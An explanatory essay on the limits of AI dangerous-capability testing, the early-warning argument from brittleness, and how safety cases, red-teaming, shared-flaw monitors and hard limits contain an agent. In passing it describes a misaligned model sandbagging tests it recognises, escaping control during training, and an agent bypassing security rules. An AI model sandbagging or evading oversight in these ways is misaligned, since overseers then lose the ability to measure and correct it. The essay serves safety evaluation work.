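A failure should reassure people less if a dangerous model would often fail the same test. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a devastating cyberattack. They then ask it to count coffee mugs in a picture, a test that 95% of harmless models and 90% of dangerous ones fail. If it fails, the probability that it is dangerous drops only to 19%.

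A test of hacking itself would be much more informative. Developers use such tests in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. They argue that if testers try and fail to get a model to do something dangerous, the model can't do it in use either.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but can't prove that an ability is missing, because a model may fail only because the testers used the wrong instructions or tools. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts.

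Suppose that harmless models always fail a hacking test, and that dangerous ones fail 30% of the time because the testers haven't found the right setup. One failure then lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 7%. Three failures would lower it to under 1% if the tests' errors were independent. If all three tests used the same setup, the probability would still be 7%.

Every test also has its own distribution of tasks, which differs from the distribution in real use. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same distribution. But an attacker isn't limited to that distribution and can look for the tasks the model does best. Real use may also allow more time, or include examples from which the model can learn a missing skill as it works.

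A model may also be able to tell a test from real use. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned system might recognize that it is being tested for a dangerous ability, such as hacking, and deliberately perform badly. Developers can sometimes bring out a hidden ability by training the model on examples, but this doesn't work for abilities that no human can demonstrate.

The inability argument is more useful against misuse than against a system acting on its own. To rule out misuse, testers need to be better than likely attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. They have some advantages, such as access to versions without trained refusals, but lose them if someone steals the model. A misaligned system might use abilities that no tester found. In both cases, failure on a simple task is reassuring only if the route to harm requires that skill and nobody else can supply it.

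### Warning from visible failures

Some people expect brittleness to protect humanity by revealing problems early:

1. A brittle system makes many visible mistakes.
2. *Failures and abilities appear in much the same order in every system, so minor failures come before catastrophic ones, and early signs of a dangerous ability come before the ability itself.*
3. People notice in time to repair the system, limit its use, or exploit its weaknesses to stop it.
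4. So a brittle system won't cause a catastrophe without warning.

This argument has considerable merit. Small accidents are usually far more common than large ones, and some lead to changes. For example, OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion. If only one failure in 100 is catastrophic, and severity is random, the first failure has a 99% chance of being minor. But people also have to respond quickly. If they act only after 20 failures, there is an 18% chance that at least one will have been catastrophic.

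The severity of a failure may depend on its cause, though. A system's everyday mistakes could come from poor perception, while its worst failure comes from a wrong goal that affects its behavior only when it has real authority. Fixing the mistakes wouldn't reveal the goal and might persuade people to give the system that authority sooner.

Barnett and Thiergart raise a similar problem about abilities. AI companies' safety frameworks have relied on tests detecting an early form of a dangerous ability before the full version emerges. If the early form appears four months before the full one, and a company tests every six months, there is a one in three chance that no test will fall between them. There may also be no gap, because a single improvement can produce both forms at once. Even a test at the end of training may come too late for a misaligned system, which could escape control during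 training or while the company is using it internally.

Stopping a system by exploiting its weaknesses is harder than it sounds, because KataGo's attackers had a copy to practice on and defenders may not. If developers leave a known flaw in place so they can use it to stop the system, criminals and hostile governments could exploit it too, but repairing the flaw removes that way of stopping the system. An ordinary shutdown mechanism that the system can't reach would be much safer.

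### Safety cases without the convergence premise

A developer that can't assume convergence needs separate evidence for each way its system could cause harm. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to manage its cloud servers. An outsider might trick the agent into handing over passwords, or the agent might bypass a security rule to finish a task or spread a faulty setting to every machine. A low rate of ordinary mistakes would be weak evidence that the agent can resist being tricked. An agent that does resist tricks might still bypass a security rule when the official way to finish a task is blocked.

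The company should therefore change the conditions on purpose. It could block the official procedure, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did, break some of the tools, and remove clues that the agent is in a test. It should also pay people to attack the agent and record how much effort they need to succeed. If the agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a serious failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but only in conditions like the ones it tested.

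Something will eventually happen that no test covered, so the company also has to limit what any single failure can do. Adding safeguards helps less than it seems if they share a weakness. If three monitors each miss one attack in 100 and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same attack one time in a million. But if they use the same underlying model, and half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw they share, about one attack in 200 gets past all three.

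Some limits don't depend on anyone's judgment of what the agent is doing. The company can let the agent change only a few servers at a time, keep backups the agent can't delete, and give it passwords that expire within hours. These limits contain the damage whether the agent is confused, deceived or pursuing a wrong goal, as long as it can't change them.
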